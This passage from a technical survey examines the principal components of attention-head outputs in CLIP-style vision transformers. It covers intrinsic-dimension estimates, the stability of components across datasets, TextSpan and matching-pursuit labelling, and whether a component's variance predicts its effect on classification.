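The best evidence for this interpretation comes from convolutional networks. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, found the same rise and fall of the TwoNN estimate in these networks. In the last hidden layer of one of them, VGG-16, PCA needed about 200 components for 90% of the variance, but TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18. To check that TwoNN was not simply producing low numbers, they also applied it to Gaussian data with the same covariance matrix as the real data. PCA gives the same result for both datasets, but TwoNN gave a dimension about a hundred times larger for the Gaussian data, so the real data must have structure that the covariance matrix does not capture. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) measured curvature directly in convolutional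 networks and found highly curved data at the output layer in every case.

The same Gaussian control would strengthen the case for attention heads, because TwoNN underestimates dimensions above about 20. Ansuini and colleagues warn of this bias and treat such values as lower bounds. A late head with perfectly flat data in 60 dimensions would therefore also show a gap between the two counts, though a smaller one.

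Clusters can also produce a gap between the TwoNN and PCA estimates, even when nothing in the data is curved. For example, a dataset could have 65 separate groups of images, each varying along one short line, with the centres of the groups scattered through 64 dimensions. TwoNN would give about 1, because nearly every point's closest neighbours belong to its own group, but PCA would need up to 64 components to describe where the groups are. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a late head that separates some of them sharply could produce contributions of this kind.

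The estimate also depends on the number of images. With more points, the nearest neighbours are closer together, and small random variation starts to count as extra dimensions. Facco and colleagues showed this by adding slight noise in 20 other directions to a flat sheet. The estimate was 2 at around 1,000 points and rose as they added more. They recommend repeating the estimate on smaller samples and looking for a range of sample sizes over which it stays constant. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that estimates for whole hidden layers grew with the sample, but the same layer always had the highest estimate. The rise and fall with depth is therefore more reliable than any single value.

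Sensitivity to small variation also explains why TwoNN sometimes gives the larger number. For the first MLP in OpenCLIP, six components explain 99% of the variance, but the TwoNN estimate is 9.0 because the remaining 1% still affects which points are closest to each other.

Because of this gap, one property of the images can be spread over several of a head's components. If a late head's output moves along a curve as the property changes, the scores on several components will change together in a fixed pattern, and no single component will correspond to the property.

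### Other measured spectra

In *NS-Attention*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured much more concentrated outputs in small vision transformers trained on the tiny photographs of the CIFAR datasets. Each head was only 16 numbers wide. The leading direction accounted for 72% of the squared length of a head's output on average, and the effective rank was about 2.5 out of 16.

These numbers can't be compared with the 10% that Basile and colleagues found in late layers. Jiang and colleagues ran a separate SVD for each head and each image, with the 65 tokens as the data points. They did not subtract the mean, so the leading direction may mostly reflect what all the tokens of an image have in common. They also measured the head outputs before the output weights were applied, and calculated effective rank from squared singular values.

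Their main experiment suggests that a head can work without such a concentrated output. They trained the networks with an added step that flattens the singular values of every head's output. On CIFAR-100, the leading share fell to 61% and the effective rank rose to 3.0, while accuracy increased from 72.43% to 73.25%. Jiang and colleagues point out that this does not prove the flatter spectrum caused the gain.

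Wang and colleagues also compared attention and MLP outputs in language models by counting singular values. They collected 10 million token vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which uses 4,096 numbers per token. In the attention output, about 3,060 singular values (74.7%) exceeded 1% of the largest one, compared with 100% in the MLP output. This threshold is low, since a component at 1% of the largest singular value has only a ten-thousandth of the largest component's variance. The count is for a whole layer, not for single heads.

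The steady rise with depth may also be specific to heads and to photographs. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* counts the components needed to explain 95% of the variance in whole hidden states, with time series as input. The count peaked in the middle layers of DINOv2 and had two peaks in both CLIP and the related model SigLIP 2.

### Comparing a head's components across datasets

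A head's components describe how its output varies over one collection of images. If they changed completely on another collection, they would describe the head itself poorly. To test whether they change, Basile and colleagues compared each head's components on ImageNet with its components on 13 other image sets. The sets contain different images, so the researchers compared the components' directions rather than individual images.

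Their measure, the normalised spectral cosine similarity, starts with two lists of components and their singular values. It finds the pair of components, one from each list, with the largest inner product, sets that pair aside, and repeats the search among the rest. For pair number r, it multiplies the inner product by both singular values to get sᵣ. The similarity is

√( Σ sᵣ² / Σ (wᵣ w′ᵣ)² )

where wᵣ and w′ᵣ are the r-th largest singular values in the two lists. It equals 1 if the directions and their ranking are the same. The published formula left some room for interpretation. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a thesis by one of the study's two lead authors, specifies that the inner product alone decides the pairing and that the weights in the denominator are in decreasing order. Neither version takes the absolute value of the inner product, so anyone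 who applies the formula as printed has to align the arbitrary signs of the components first.

The similarity measure can change even when the components span the same subspace. For example, take a head with two components and singular values of 6 and 2. If both components turn by 30 degrees within their plane on the second dataset, the similarity is 0.87. If they keep their directions but swap places in the ranking, it is 0.47. The plane is the same in both cases, so the principal angles, the standard way to compare subspaces, would all be zero. The measure also gives most of the weight to the leading components. In this example, the second component explains 10% of the variance but has 1.2% of the weight in the score.

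The 13 sets ranged from scenes, textures and cars to satellite images, handwritten digits and pure noise. In OpenCLIP, the earliest heads had almost identical components on all of them, and deeper heads had less similar ones. The sets most similar to ImageNet were those that share its classes or contain generic images, such as SUN397 (scenes) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of ImageNet classes). CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain the same kind of small photographs, had nearly the same pattern of similarities across heads.

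The datasets also ranked in much the same order in every model. Basile and colleagues averaged the similarities over all heads to get one number for each dataset and model, and these numbers had a mean correlation of 0.97 between models. This is good evidence that the measure reflects something about the images and not the quirks of one network. It does not imply that individual heads match across models, because averaging removes the differences between heads.

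In the last layers, only a few heads stood out for each dataset. Three of them, in OpenCLIP, have an intuitive explanation:

- Head 7 of layer 22 responds to seasons. Its components on ImageNet closely matched those on SUN397, on EuroSAT (satellite images) and on GTSRB (German road signs), all of which contain outdoor scenery.
- Head 11 of layer 22 responds to shades of grey. Its components on ImageNet and on ImageNet-Sketch were extremely different. The sketches have no colour, so the head cannot separate colour pictures from grey ones there.
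- Head 10 of layer 23 responds to numbers, and its components stood out as similar on MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers).

Head 1 of layer 23 also scored highly on both sets of digits, but it scored highly on random noise too. The noise images are a useful control because high similarity on noise probably comes from the head's weights and is weak evidence of what the head responds to.

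Basile and colleagues describe the seasons and numbers heads as "highly activated" on the matching datasets. The similarity measure can't show this, because multiplying all the singular values on one dataset by ten leaves the similarity unchanged. A head could therefore have the same components on two datasets but vary far less on one of them.

### Why close singular values make components unstable

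The lower similarity of late heads has two possible causes. They may really vary in different ways on different images, or their components may be nearly tied in size and therefore easy to turn. Two components are enough to calculate how far they turn. Suppose that the variances along two axes are a and b on the first dataset, and that a second dataset adds a small covariance c between them:

[a c; c b]

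The new components are the axes along which this covariance disappears. They are turned from the old ones by an angle θ with

tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b)

With a = 5, b = 1 and c = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.025 and the axes turn by 0.7 degrees. If b is 4.9 instead, the right-hand side is 1 and the same covariance turns the axes by 22.5 degrees.

A covariance of 0.05 is tiny, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.01 between the two scores. In a random sample of 10,000 images, chance typically produces a covariance of that size between independent scores. With 80,000 images, the typical covariance is about 0.018, which still turns the axes by roughly 10 degrees when the variances are 5 and 4.9. More images of the same kind reduce this error, but they cannot remove a covariance caused by a real difference between two datasets.

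For heads with more components, the Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a direction can turn. In the version by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the sine of the angle between the old and new component j is at most

2 × (size of the change in the covariance matrix) / (gap to the nearest other variance)

where the size of a change is its largest effect on any unit vector. For variances of 5 and 1, this gives at most 1.4 degrees, twice the true angle. For 5 and 4.9 the limit on the sine is 1, which allows any angle. As *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) explains, the classical theorem is only useful when the gap is large compared with the change.

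Late heads rarely have large gaps between the variances of neighbouring components. If the first component explains 10% of the variance and the other 63 decline from there, the average gap is less than 0.16% of the total variance. A change of that size in the covariance matrix could rotate many of the components substantially. Part of the drop in similarity with depth may therefore come from unstable components rather than from heads that behave differently. Applying the similarity measure to two random halves of ImageNet would show how much, because any difference between the halves is due to chance.

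### Stable subspaces

Several components can turn within the space they span while that space stays in place. Yu and colleagues also give a limit on how far such a space can tilt, and the only gap it depends on is the one between the variances of the components inside the space and those outside. If we add a third component with a variance of 1 to the two with variances of 5 and 4.9, that gap is 4.9 − 1 = 3.9. A change of size 0.05 can then tilt the plane of the first two components by at most about 2 degrees, though it can turn the components within the plane by far more.

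A later result from Basile and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained weights for the components of OpenCLIP's heads on ten image-classification datasets, keeping only the leading components that explain 90% of the variance. They did this once with components from ImageNet and once with components from each dataset itself. Average accuracy was 91% in both cases, so ImageNet's components worked as well for classification as the datasets' own, even though the late heads had low similarity scores. This is only indirect evidence that the subspaces match, because the trained weights could have made up for some differences.

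The subspace spanned by a head's first k components is stable only if there is a gap between the kth singular value and the next, and a head whose singular values decline smoothly may not have one. If components 10 and 11 have nearly equal variances, they may swap places on new images, changing the subspace spanned by the first ten. But the swap barely affects the explained variance, because the two components explain almost the same amount. A practical test of transfer is therefore to project the head's contributions on new images onto the old subspace and compare the variance retained with the most that any subspace of that size could retain.

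In the example with variances of 5 and 4.9, the variance along the best new direction is 5.02. The variance along the old first component is still 5.00, or 99.6% of that, despite the 22.5-degree rotation. Such a rotation makes little difference to a compact approximation, but it matters much more to someone who has named the first component, because the new one is a mixture of the old first and second components, with weights of 0.92 and 0.38.

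## How are components given a meaning?

SVD returns each principal component as an unlabeled list of 768 numbers. To find out what a component represents, a researcher can look at the images with the most extreme scores, trace a score back to parts of an image, or search for words whose embeddings point in the same direction. The first two methods work with any vision transformer. The third requires an embedding space shared by images and text, which CLIP has but most other models lack.

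### Images with extreme scores

The simplest method is to sort the dataset by score and look at the images with the highest and lowest scores, because a component describes a contrast. Scores are relative to the head's mean contribution, so a negative score means the head added less than usual along the component or added in the opposite direction. If black-and-white photographs have the highest scores and brightly coloured ones the lowest, the component tracks how colourful an image is.

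Gandelsman and colleagues used a similar search to check text labels. They picked three late heads of ViT-L-14 at random, took ten text directions for each, and retrieved the three ImageNet validation images with the largest inner product along each direction. The images matched the text in most cases. They did not centre the contributions, but this does not affect the images' ranking, since subtracting the mean would change every image's inner product by the same amount.

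The three top-scoring images out of 50,000 are weak evidence of how a component responds to the rest. If all three show huskies in snow, the component could be responding to dogs, snow or pale backgrounds. Images sampled from the whole range of scores help to separate these possibilities, because some will show dogs without snow.

### Heatmaps for one component

A head's contribution is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so a score splits in the same way. Write pᵢ for the part of the contribution that comes from token i. The score on component vⱼ is then

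tⱼ = Σᵢ vⱼ·pᵢ − vⱼ·m

where m is the head's mean contribution. Arranging the numbers vⱼ·pᵢ in the shape of the patch grid gives a heatmap for that component in that image.

Suppose image A from the earlier four-image example, whose centred contribution was (3, 3), consists of two patches with shares (4, 2) and (−1, 1). On the first component, (1, 1)/√2, the patches contribute 4.24 and 0, so the whole score comes from the first patch. On the second component, (1, −1)/√2, they contribute 1.41 and −1.41, so the image's score is zero although both patches have a strong effect. A heatmap can therefore show opposing contributions that cancel in the score.

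Gandelsman and colleagues drew such heatmaps for text directions. For each example image, they showed the directions with the most positive and most negative coefficients. Head 13 of layer 22 responds to geographical location, and for one photograph its strongest direction was "Photo taken in Paris, France". The patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to it. As with their heatmaps for whole images, the positions are approximate, because tokens in late layers also contain information from other patches.

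They also measured how well the split by patch finds objects. They summed over all heads, made a heatmap for the name of the object, and applied a threshold to separate the object from the background. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, this classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best of six other heatmap methods. The test supports the split in general, but the evidence for a single direction of a single head consists of example images.

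### TextSpan

The quickest way to name a component with words is to compute its cosine similarity with many text vectors and read off the closest. TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues introduced, leaves out the principal components and searches for text directions that explain the head's variation themselves. For one head, it works as follows:

1. Store the head's contributions to K images as the rows of a matrix C, and CLIP's text vectors for 3,498 descriptions as the rows of a matrix R.
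2. Project every text vector onto the space that the contributions span. This removes whatever the head cannot write.
3. For each description, compute its inner product with every image's contribution, and take the variance of these numbers across the images.
4. Choose the description with the highest variance.
5. Subtract from every contribution its projection onto the chosen text direction, and do the same to every text vector in the pool.
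6. Go back to step 3, until there are m descriptions. The experiments used values of m from 10 to 60.

Because of step 5, a near-synonym of a chosen description gets no credit for variation that the first one has already explained.

The variance in step 3 for a text vector r is rᵀΣr, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the contributions. PCA maximises the same expression over all unit vectors. TextSpan maximises it over a finite list of text vectors, so it is close to PCA restricted to that list.

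PCA can choose one direction at a time because the best set of r directions always contains the best set of r − 1. This no longer holds when the directions must come from a fixed list of texts, so the description that looks best on its own may not belong to the best pair. The published algorithm also does not rescale the text vectors after step 2. The variance for a text vector equals its squared length times the variance along its direction, so descriptions that keep more of their length after the projection are more likely to be chosen.

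The four-image example shows how this works. Its covariance matrix is [5 4; 4 5], and the pool here has three invented descriptions.

| Description | Text vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector left after round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | (0.8, 0.6) | 8.84 | none | – |
| ice | (1, 0) | 5.00 | (0.36, −0.48) | 0.42 |
| letters | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.16 | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.16 |

TextSpan chooses "snow", which explains 88.4% of the variance, compared with 90% for the first principal component. What is left of "ice" now points in exactly the same direction as "letters", and either would explain all of the remaining variance. TextSpan chooses "letters" because its vector is longer.

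If the pool had contained only "snow" and "ice", the second direction would have received the label "ice", even though it is 53 degrees from the text vector for "ice". From the second round on, a label represents what is left of a description after the earlier ones are removed, which may be a small part of its meaning.

### The link to matching pursuit

Researchers in signal processing have studied this kind of search since the 1990s. Matching pursuit approximates a signal with a few vectors from a fixed dictionary. It picks the vector whose inner product with the signal is largest in absolute value, subtracts that vector's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) also refits all the coefficients after each choice, which keeps the remainder orthogonal to every vector chosen so far. Simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP) approximates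 many signals together, using the same dictionary vectors for all of them.

Basile and colleagues proved that TextSpan is SOMP with two modifications. TextSpan filters the dictionary in step 2, and it also uses a different rule for choosing entries. SOMP sums the absolute inner products over all images, while TextSpan takes their variance.

TextSpan trims its text vectors in every round and SOMP never changes its dictionary, but the proof shows that this difference does not affect the result. After each round, what remains of the contributions is orthogonal to the chosen directions, so the part of a text vector that lies along those directions adds nothing to its inner products with the remainder. Both algorithms therefore choose the same description and then remove the same subspace. In the example, "ice" has a variance of 0.42 in the second round with either its full vector or the trimmed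 one.

The rule for choosing a description can matter when the contributions are not centred. With a sum of absolute values, a description scores higher if it matches what the head adds to every image, while variance ignores this constant part.

### What the lists look like

Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to all 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L-14. The table lists the first five descriptions, in shortened form, for six of these heads.

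| Head | First five descriptions | Their name for the head |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro; Cyprus; Seoul | Geo-locations |
| Layer 22, head 8 | The letters V, F, D, T, X | Letters |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Charcoal grey; sepia; white backdrop; black and white; red | Colors |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Six subjects; four people; the numbers 3, 10, fifteen | Counting |
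| Layer 20, head 5 | Samoa; urban nostalgia; the letter K; Colorado Rockies; serendipitous discovery | None |
| Layer 21, head 4 | Dogs; a bridge; the letter R; dramatic skies; castle walls | None |

TextSpan produces the lists of descriptions, but people chose the names, so two groups can interpret the same head differently. Gandelsman and colleagues call head 11 of layer 22 a colour head, while Basile and colleagues describe it as specialised in shades of grey, which fits four of the five descriptions better. The name "counting" covers two different properties, the number of people in a picture and the numeral that appears in it.

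Some researchers have tried to make this step more systematic. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) uses ChatGPT to find the property that the descriptions in each list share. It also measures how entangled a model's heads are. Two large CLIP models scored 0.34 and 0.36, and four base-size models scored between 0.44 and 0.54, so the heads of the larger models were easier to tell apart. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) adds a Concept Consistency Score, which measures how well a head's descriptions fit its label.

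Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads do not capture a single property, and most of their lists for layer 20 are mixed. They suggest that a head may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack descriptions of the property it tracks, or that several heads may have a role only in combination. TextSpan cannot distinguish these cases because it returns the requested number of descriptions for any head.

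The letters head is among the best-supported examples. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites Basile and colleagues as also reporting late-layer heads that respond to letters. However, Basile and colleagues used the same kind of model and the same pool of descriptions as Gandelsman and colleagues, so their result is a weak replication.

### Does the first component carry the head's meaning?

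TextSpan describes a head's whole output, and SVD splits that output into components. Basile and colleagues tested whether TextSpan's descriptions mostly reflect the first component. For each of the 64 late heads of OpenCLIP's large model, they ran TextSpan on all the contributions and kept five descriptions. They then chose five descriptions from the same pool for the first principal component alone, using OMP because it approximates a single vector.

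To compare the two sets, they calculated

Z = |sim − μ| / σ

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the two sets, and μ is the average similarity between TextSpan's descriptions and the entire pool. Maiorca specifies that σ is the standard deviation of those similarities. Z therefore measures how unusual the agreement is compared with descriptions in general. If μ were 0.5 and σ were 0.08, a similarity of 0.9 between the two sets would give a Z-score of 5.

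A baseline like this is needed because sentences about images all resemble each other to some extent. Taking the absolute value of the Z-score is less helpful, because in the same example a similarity of 0.1 would also give a score of 5, even though the two sets would then be unusually different.

The letters head reached nearly 5, and its two lists were almost the same. Other heads scored much lower, including head 8 of layer 20, which responds to scenery and whose two lists had only a broad theme in common. Basile and colleagues conclude that the first component captures nearly all the essential information about some heads' roles, while other heads' roles are spread over several components.

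When they repeated the test with the second component, 37 of the 64 heads had a Z-score below 1 and seven had one above 2. The highest score, 3.73, belonged to head 0 of layer 22, whose TextSpan descriptions are about textures and patterns. The counting head scored 2.90. Describing these heads by their first component alone could miss part of what they do.

A component can fit its head's theme despite a low score. The second component of the geo-locations head scored only 1.47, yet four of the five descriptions OMP chose for it were places, including Hungary and the Canadian Rockies. The pool contains many place names, which probably raises the average similarity that the score uses as its baseline.

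TextSpan's first selection and the first component both maximise variance, so some agreement is also built into the test. A high Z-score is good evidence that the first component dominates TextSpan's list, but it is not independent evidence that the list describes the head correctly, because both methods select from the same pool.

### Models without a text space

DeiT, DINO and most other vision transformers have no text encoder. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore translate their heads' contributions into CLIP's space. They learn a separate linear map fᵢ for every late head and MLP, so that the mapped contributions cᵢ add up to a vector close to CLIP's representation z of the same image. Training minimises

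average of [1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), z)] + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

The first term measures how much the sum's direction differs from that of CLIP's vector. The second penalises maps that are not orthogonal, meaning maps that change lengths or angles. Training needs images but no labels.

The penalty is meant to protect the roles of the heads. Suppose a head's output varies more with shape than with texture. A map that stretched the texture direction could reverse this order, and the text labels would then reflect the map's stretching rather than the head's output. Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that if the maps must preserve the order of lengths both within a head and between heads, each must be an orthogonal map times a constant that all of them share. An exactly orthogonal map would also leave the singular values unchanged and move each principal component to a new direction in CLIP's space,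 where researchers could compare it with text.

However, even a perfectly orthogonal map can add meaning that the original head does not have. A rotation can carry any single direction onto any other, and the training objective measures only how closely the sum over all heads resembles CLIP's vector, which contains information about the whole picture. Suppose that a DeiT head responds to pointed ears, and that most of the training images with pointed ears show huskies in snow. Training may then favor a map that sends the ear direction towards "snow". The head would be labeled "snow" because snow appears in those images, even though the head responds to ears.

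Balasubramanian and colleagues could check for such errors in a base-size DeiT model because it has a classifier trained on ImageNet. The classifier stores one vector per class in the model's own space, so TextSpan can use those vectors as its dictionary without a map. This gave ten reference classes for every head and MLP. They then applied the learned maps, ran TextSpan with CLIP's text vectors for the same class names, and counted exact matches with the reference classes.

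| Type of map | Share of the ten classes that match | Cosine distance to CLIP's vector |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all heads and MLPs | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with the penalty | 0.185 | 0.17 |

With 1,000 classes, random lists of ten labels would match at a rate of about 0.01, so the maps clearly transfer some information. But even with the best version, fewer than two labels in ten match. In one example, the reference list contained indoor scenes and furniture, such as wardrobe, desk and refrigerator. The mapped list included bathtub, dining table and bookstore, but also snorkel, red wolf and a kind of mushroom. Exact matching is strict, since "filing cabinet" counts as a miss when the reference is "medicine cabinet", but unrelated labels such as red wolf are harder to explain this way.

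Image searches in the models' own spaces give better evidence that the heads themselves specialise. Balasubramanian and colleagues used the maps only to select heads relevant to a property, then compared images by those heads' original contributions. For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" heads retrieved leopards, while the "fabric" heads retrieved other bags made of a similar glossy material. The researchers tuned the number of heads for each image, so these examples show that such searches can work, but not how often they do.

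They also argue against giving each head a single label, since several heads often share a property and one head often encodes several. They instead score every pair of head and property. To compute a score, they restrict both the head's mapped contribution and the full mapped representation to the directions of a few example texts, such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern", and measure how strongly the two correlate across images. These scores apply to whole heads and MLPs. They leave open whether particular directions within a head correspond to particular properties.

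### Generative models

Models that generate text have a built-in dictionary, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token (a word or part of a word). The model's last step multiplies its final state by this matrix, and the inner product of the state with a row determines how likely the row's token is to come next. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) used these rows as the dictionary for SOMP.

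Researchers applied matching pursuit to attention heads in Mistral-7B, a language model, as it processed trivia questions. The first five tokens selected for one head were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". For another, they were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". An older technique, the logit lens, compares a single vector with the unembedding matrix, which amounts to one step of matching pursuit on one example. When the researchers combined logit lens results over many questions, the list for the head that had given months included "Sunday" and "breakfast".

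Researchers can also use SOMP to find heads that match a chosen concept. They keep only the rows for relevant words, such as colour names, and rank the heads by how much of each head's variance these rows explain. *Head Pursuit* tests the ranking by reversing the sign of the top heads' outputs while the model runs, and compares the effect with that of doing the same to random heads from the same layers.

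One of the models was LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a language model that receives image tokens from a vision encoder. Reversing 16 colour heads in the language model cut the number of colour words in its captions to 18% of the original, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed at 91%. For a photograph of a dog, the caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Reversing random heads instead raised the number of colour words to 115%. On handwritten digits, reversing the top 32 heads for the class names reduced accuracy to 12% of its original level, compared with 99% for random heads.

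This result is stronger evidence than a coherent list of words because it shows that the selected heads affect the concept in the output. However, it supports the choice of heads, not each direction within them, and it combines direct and indirect effects. The heads are also in the part of the model that generates text, whereas a CLIP image encoder produces no text in which a researcher could count colour words.

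### How far can the labels be trusted?

A search through a list always finds a closest entry, even if it fits poorly, so every label depends on the list. Gandelsman and colleagues built their list of 3,498 descriptions by asking ChatGPT for general characteristics of images, then for more examples of certain patterns, such as colours and letters. A head that responds to letters therefore had many descriptions to match, while a head that responds to something ChatGPT did not mention would receive a mixture of descriptions that only roughly fit. The descriptions preserved more of CLIP's accuracy than common English words or random vectors, which suggests that they cover much of what matters for ImageNet.

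*Head Pursuit* shows that an unsuitable dictionary can make the search select the wrong heads. When Basile and colleagues looked for heads related to sentiment in the model Gemma 3, they had to restrict the dictionary to single-token words. Otherwise SOMP selected heads that specialise in producing individual letters and are unrelated to sentiment.

SVD provides a useful check because no description can explain more variance than the first principal component. The ratio of the variance explained by the best description to that explained by the first component therefore shows how well the pool covers the head's main direction. In the invented example, the ratio was 8.84 to 9, an excellent fit. If the best description explained only a fifth as much variance as the first component, it would be a poor name for that component, even if the list of descriptions looked coherent.

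Another problem is that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, which researchers call the modality gap. Centring the contributions removes what all images have in common, but the text vectors still share a large common part. If a head's output varies along that part, every description gets a high variance, and the choice between them depends on small differences. Subtracting the average text vector before the comparison would reduce this problem.

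The small width of a head also keeps similarities low. A text vector with no particular relation to a head would have about 64/768, or 8%, of its squared length in the head's space, so its cosine similarity with any component could be at most about 0.29. A similarity of 0.2 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a label is bad, and comparing it with the rest of the pool is more informative than looking at the number alone. By the same calculation, step 2 of TextSpan can discard about 92% of such a vector's squared length, and much of the sentence's meaning with it.

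The sign of a component v is arbitrary, so a researcher has to search for text that matches v and text that matches −v. If v points towards "snow", −v does not necessarily point towards "no snow" or "desert", because CLIP's training does not place opposites in opposite directions. OMP and TextSpan both ignore the sign when they choose a description, so they can select "snow" because the head's output moves strongly away from it for some images. Only the scores show which way the output moves for each image. The directions that Gentile and colleagues extract from a head's weights have the same ambiguity.

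The most basic difficulty in judging a component's label is that nobody knows the correct one. Even the reference labels for DeiT came from TextSpan, with a different dictionary. A component may also mix several concepts, in which case no short name would be right. A label can still be judged by how well people can use it to predict the component's scores on new images. One test would be to show people the label and pairs of new images, and ask which image in each pair scores higher. Looking at the images that Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved is an informal version of this test, but a reader who sees the label and the matching images together can easily find a connection between them.

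## Does a large singular value mean that a component matters for the prediction?

A large singular value means that a head's output varies a lot along a component, but the model's predictions may not depend on that variation. A zero-shot classifier uses the image representation only through its inner products with the class vectors, so a component with a small singular value can affect many predictions even when one with a large singular value affects none. A researcher can therefore rank a head's components by how much they vary or by how much they affect the decision. Ranking them by their effect requires choosing a set of classes, which SVD does not use.

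### From a component's variance to the margin

Take two classes, scale their text vectors to length one, and write d for the first vector minus the second. As before, the length of the image vector can be left out. The head's part of the margin on image k is then cₖ·d, and writing cₖ in terms of its components gives

cₖ·d = m·d + tₖ₁(v₁·d) + tₖ₂(v₂·d) + …

Component j changes the margin by its score times vⱼ·d. The score has variance sⱼ²/K over the dataset, and vⱼ·d is the same for every image, so

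variance that component j gives the margin = (sⱼ²/K) (vⱼ·d)²

Scores on different components are uncorrelated, so these variances add up to the variance of the head's whole part of the margin.

In the four-image example, suppose that the two classes have the text vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that d = (1, −1).

| Component | Share of the head's variance | Variance of the scores | v·d | Variance given to the margin |
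|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, (1, 1)/√2 | 90% | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, (1, −1)/√2 | 10% | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |

For image A, the contribution (3, 3) raises both class scores by 3 and doesn't change the margin. For image C, the contribution (1, −1) raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, which changes the margin by 2. Only the component with 10% of the variance affects the margin between these two classes, even though the other component has 90%. For two classes whose vectors differ along (1, 1), only the component with 90% would affect it.

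These are extreme cases. In general, the first component contributes more variance to the margin than the second if the angle between d and the first component is less than 71.6 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 3, the ratio of the two singular values. If d pointed in a random direction, this would happen about 80% of the time. The same figure holds in any number of dimensions for two components whose variances differ by a factor of nine. If their variances differ by only 10%, the larger component contributes more about 52% of the time, barely above chance. Without any knowledge of the classes, size is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two components matters more when their sizes are very different, but little help when they are similar, as they are for many components in late heads.

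For a task with many classes, a researcher can average (vⱼ·d)² over all pairs of classes, where d is the difference between the two classes' text vectors. This average is about twice the variance of vⱼ·e over the classes, where e is a class's text vector. A component matters for the task if both the images and the text vectors differ along it.

The formula measures influence, which can help or hurt accuracy. If image C belongs to the first class and D to the second, the second component pushes both towards the right answer. Swapping their labels would make both pushes harmful without changing the variance. Influence also affects accuracy only if it changes which class the model predicts. If the rest of the network gives C and D margins of +10 and −10, removing a push of 2 leaves both predictions unchanged.

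The ranking omits the term m·d because it is the same for every image. A head with a mean contribution of (5, −5) would add 10 to the first class's margin on every image, but this would not appear in any component. The formula also covers only direct effects.

### When should the two rankings agree?

CLIP's training gives some reason to expect components with large singular values to matter for the prediction. If the image vector varies along a direction that no caption uses, the variation lowers the vector's cosine similarity with the right caption without helping to tell captions apart. Training should therefore discourage large variation of this kind. But it does so only for the sum of all heads, and one head's useless variation can cancel another's. Variation that helps to match captions in general can also be of little use for a particular prediction. For example, a component that tracks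 the season helps to match photographs with captions, but does little to tell two breeds of dog apart.

The rankings disagree most when a component affects all classes equally. CLIP's text vectors share a large common part, and those of class descriptions made from one template share even more. Suppose a head's first component separates photographs from drawings. A photograph might then score higher than a drawing on every sentence of the form "A photo of a …". The component would change a thousand class scores but hardly affect the margins between them. Subtracting the average class vector from each class vector before taking inner products makes such a component easy to spot and leaves all the margins unchanged.

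### Large components with little image content

A few extreme scores can also make a component large. If one image in a hundred has a score of 30 and the rest have a score of zero, the variance is about 9, the same as for the first component in the four-image example, even though the component has no effect on the other 99 images.

This happens on a large scale inside transformers, where a few tokens have enormous values in a few coordinates. Researchers call these values massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured their effect on the residual stream. In the middle layers of ten language models, the first component explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, even after centring. In the patch tokens of DINOv2-base, it explained 96.2%.

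They then trained networks to reconstruct these tokens from a small number of learned features. For DINOv2, the reconstruction left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3% of the variance outside the first component. The figures differ because the first component accounts for 96.2% of the total variance and the reconstruction captured it almost perfectly, so nearly all of the error lay in the other components. An approximation can therefore explain almost all of the total variance and still miss much of the variance in the other components.

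In DINOv2 with registers, the dominant direction nearly disappeared, and the first component's share fell to about 4%. Registers are extra tokens where the model can store intermediate results instead of using background patches. In language models, leaving out the first token of each text sometimes has a similar effect. This reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

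These figures do not apply directly to head contributions, because layer normalisation rescales each token before a head processes it. A patch with a hundred times the usual length therefore does not make the head's output a hundred times longer, though it can still affect the output by attracting attention. In the late heads that Basile and colleagues measured, the first component explained only about 10% of the variance on average, so it cannot dominate on this scale in most of them. In layers 7 to 9 of DINOv2's large model, however, the first component explained between 76% and 84% of the variance that the MLP contributed to the class token.

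Massive activations probably also explain a result in *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), which projected the residual stream of GPT-2, a small language model, onto its leading components and measured perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
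| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

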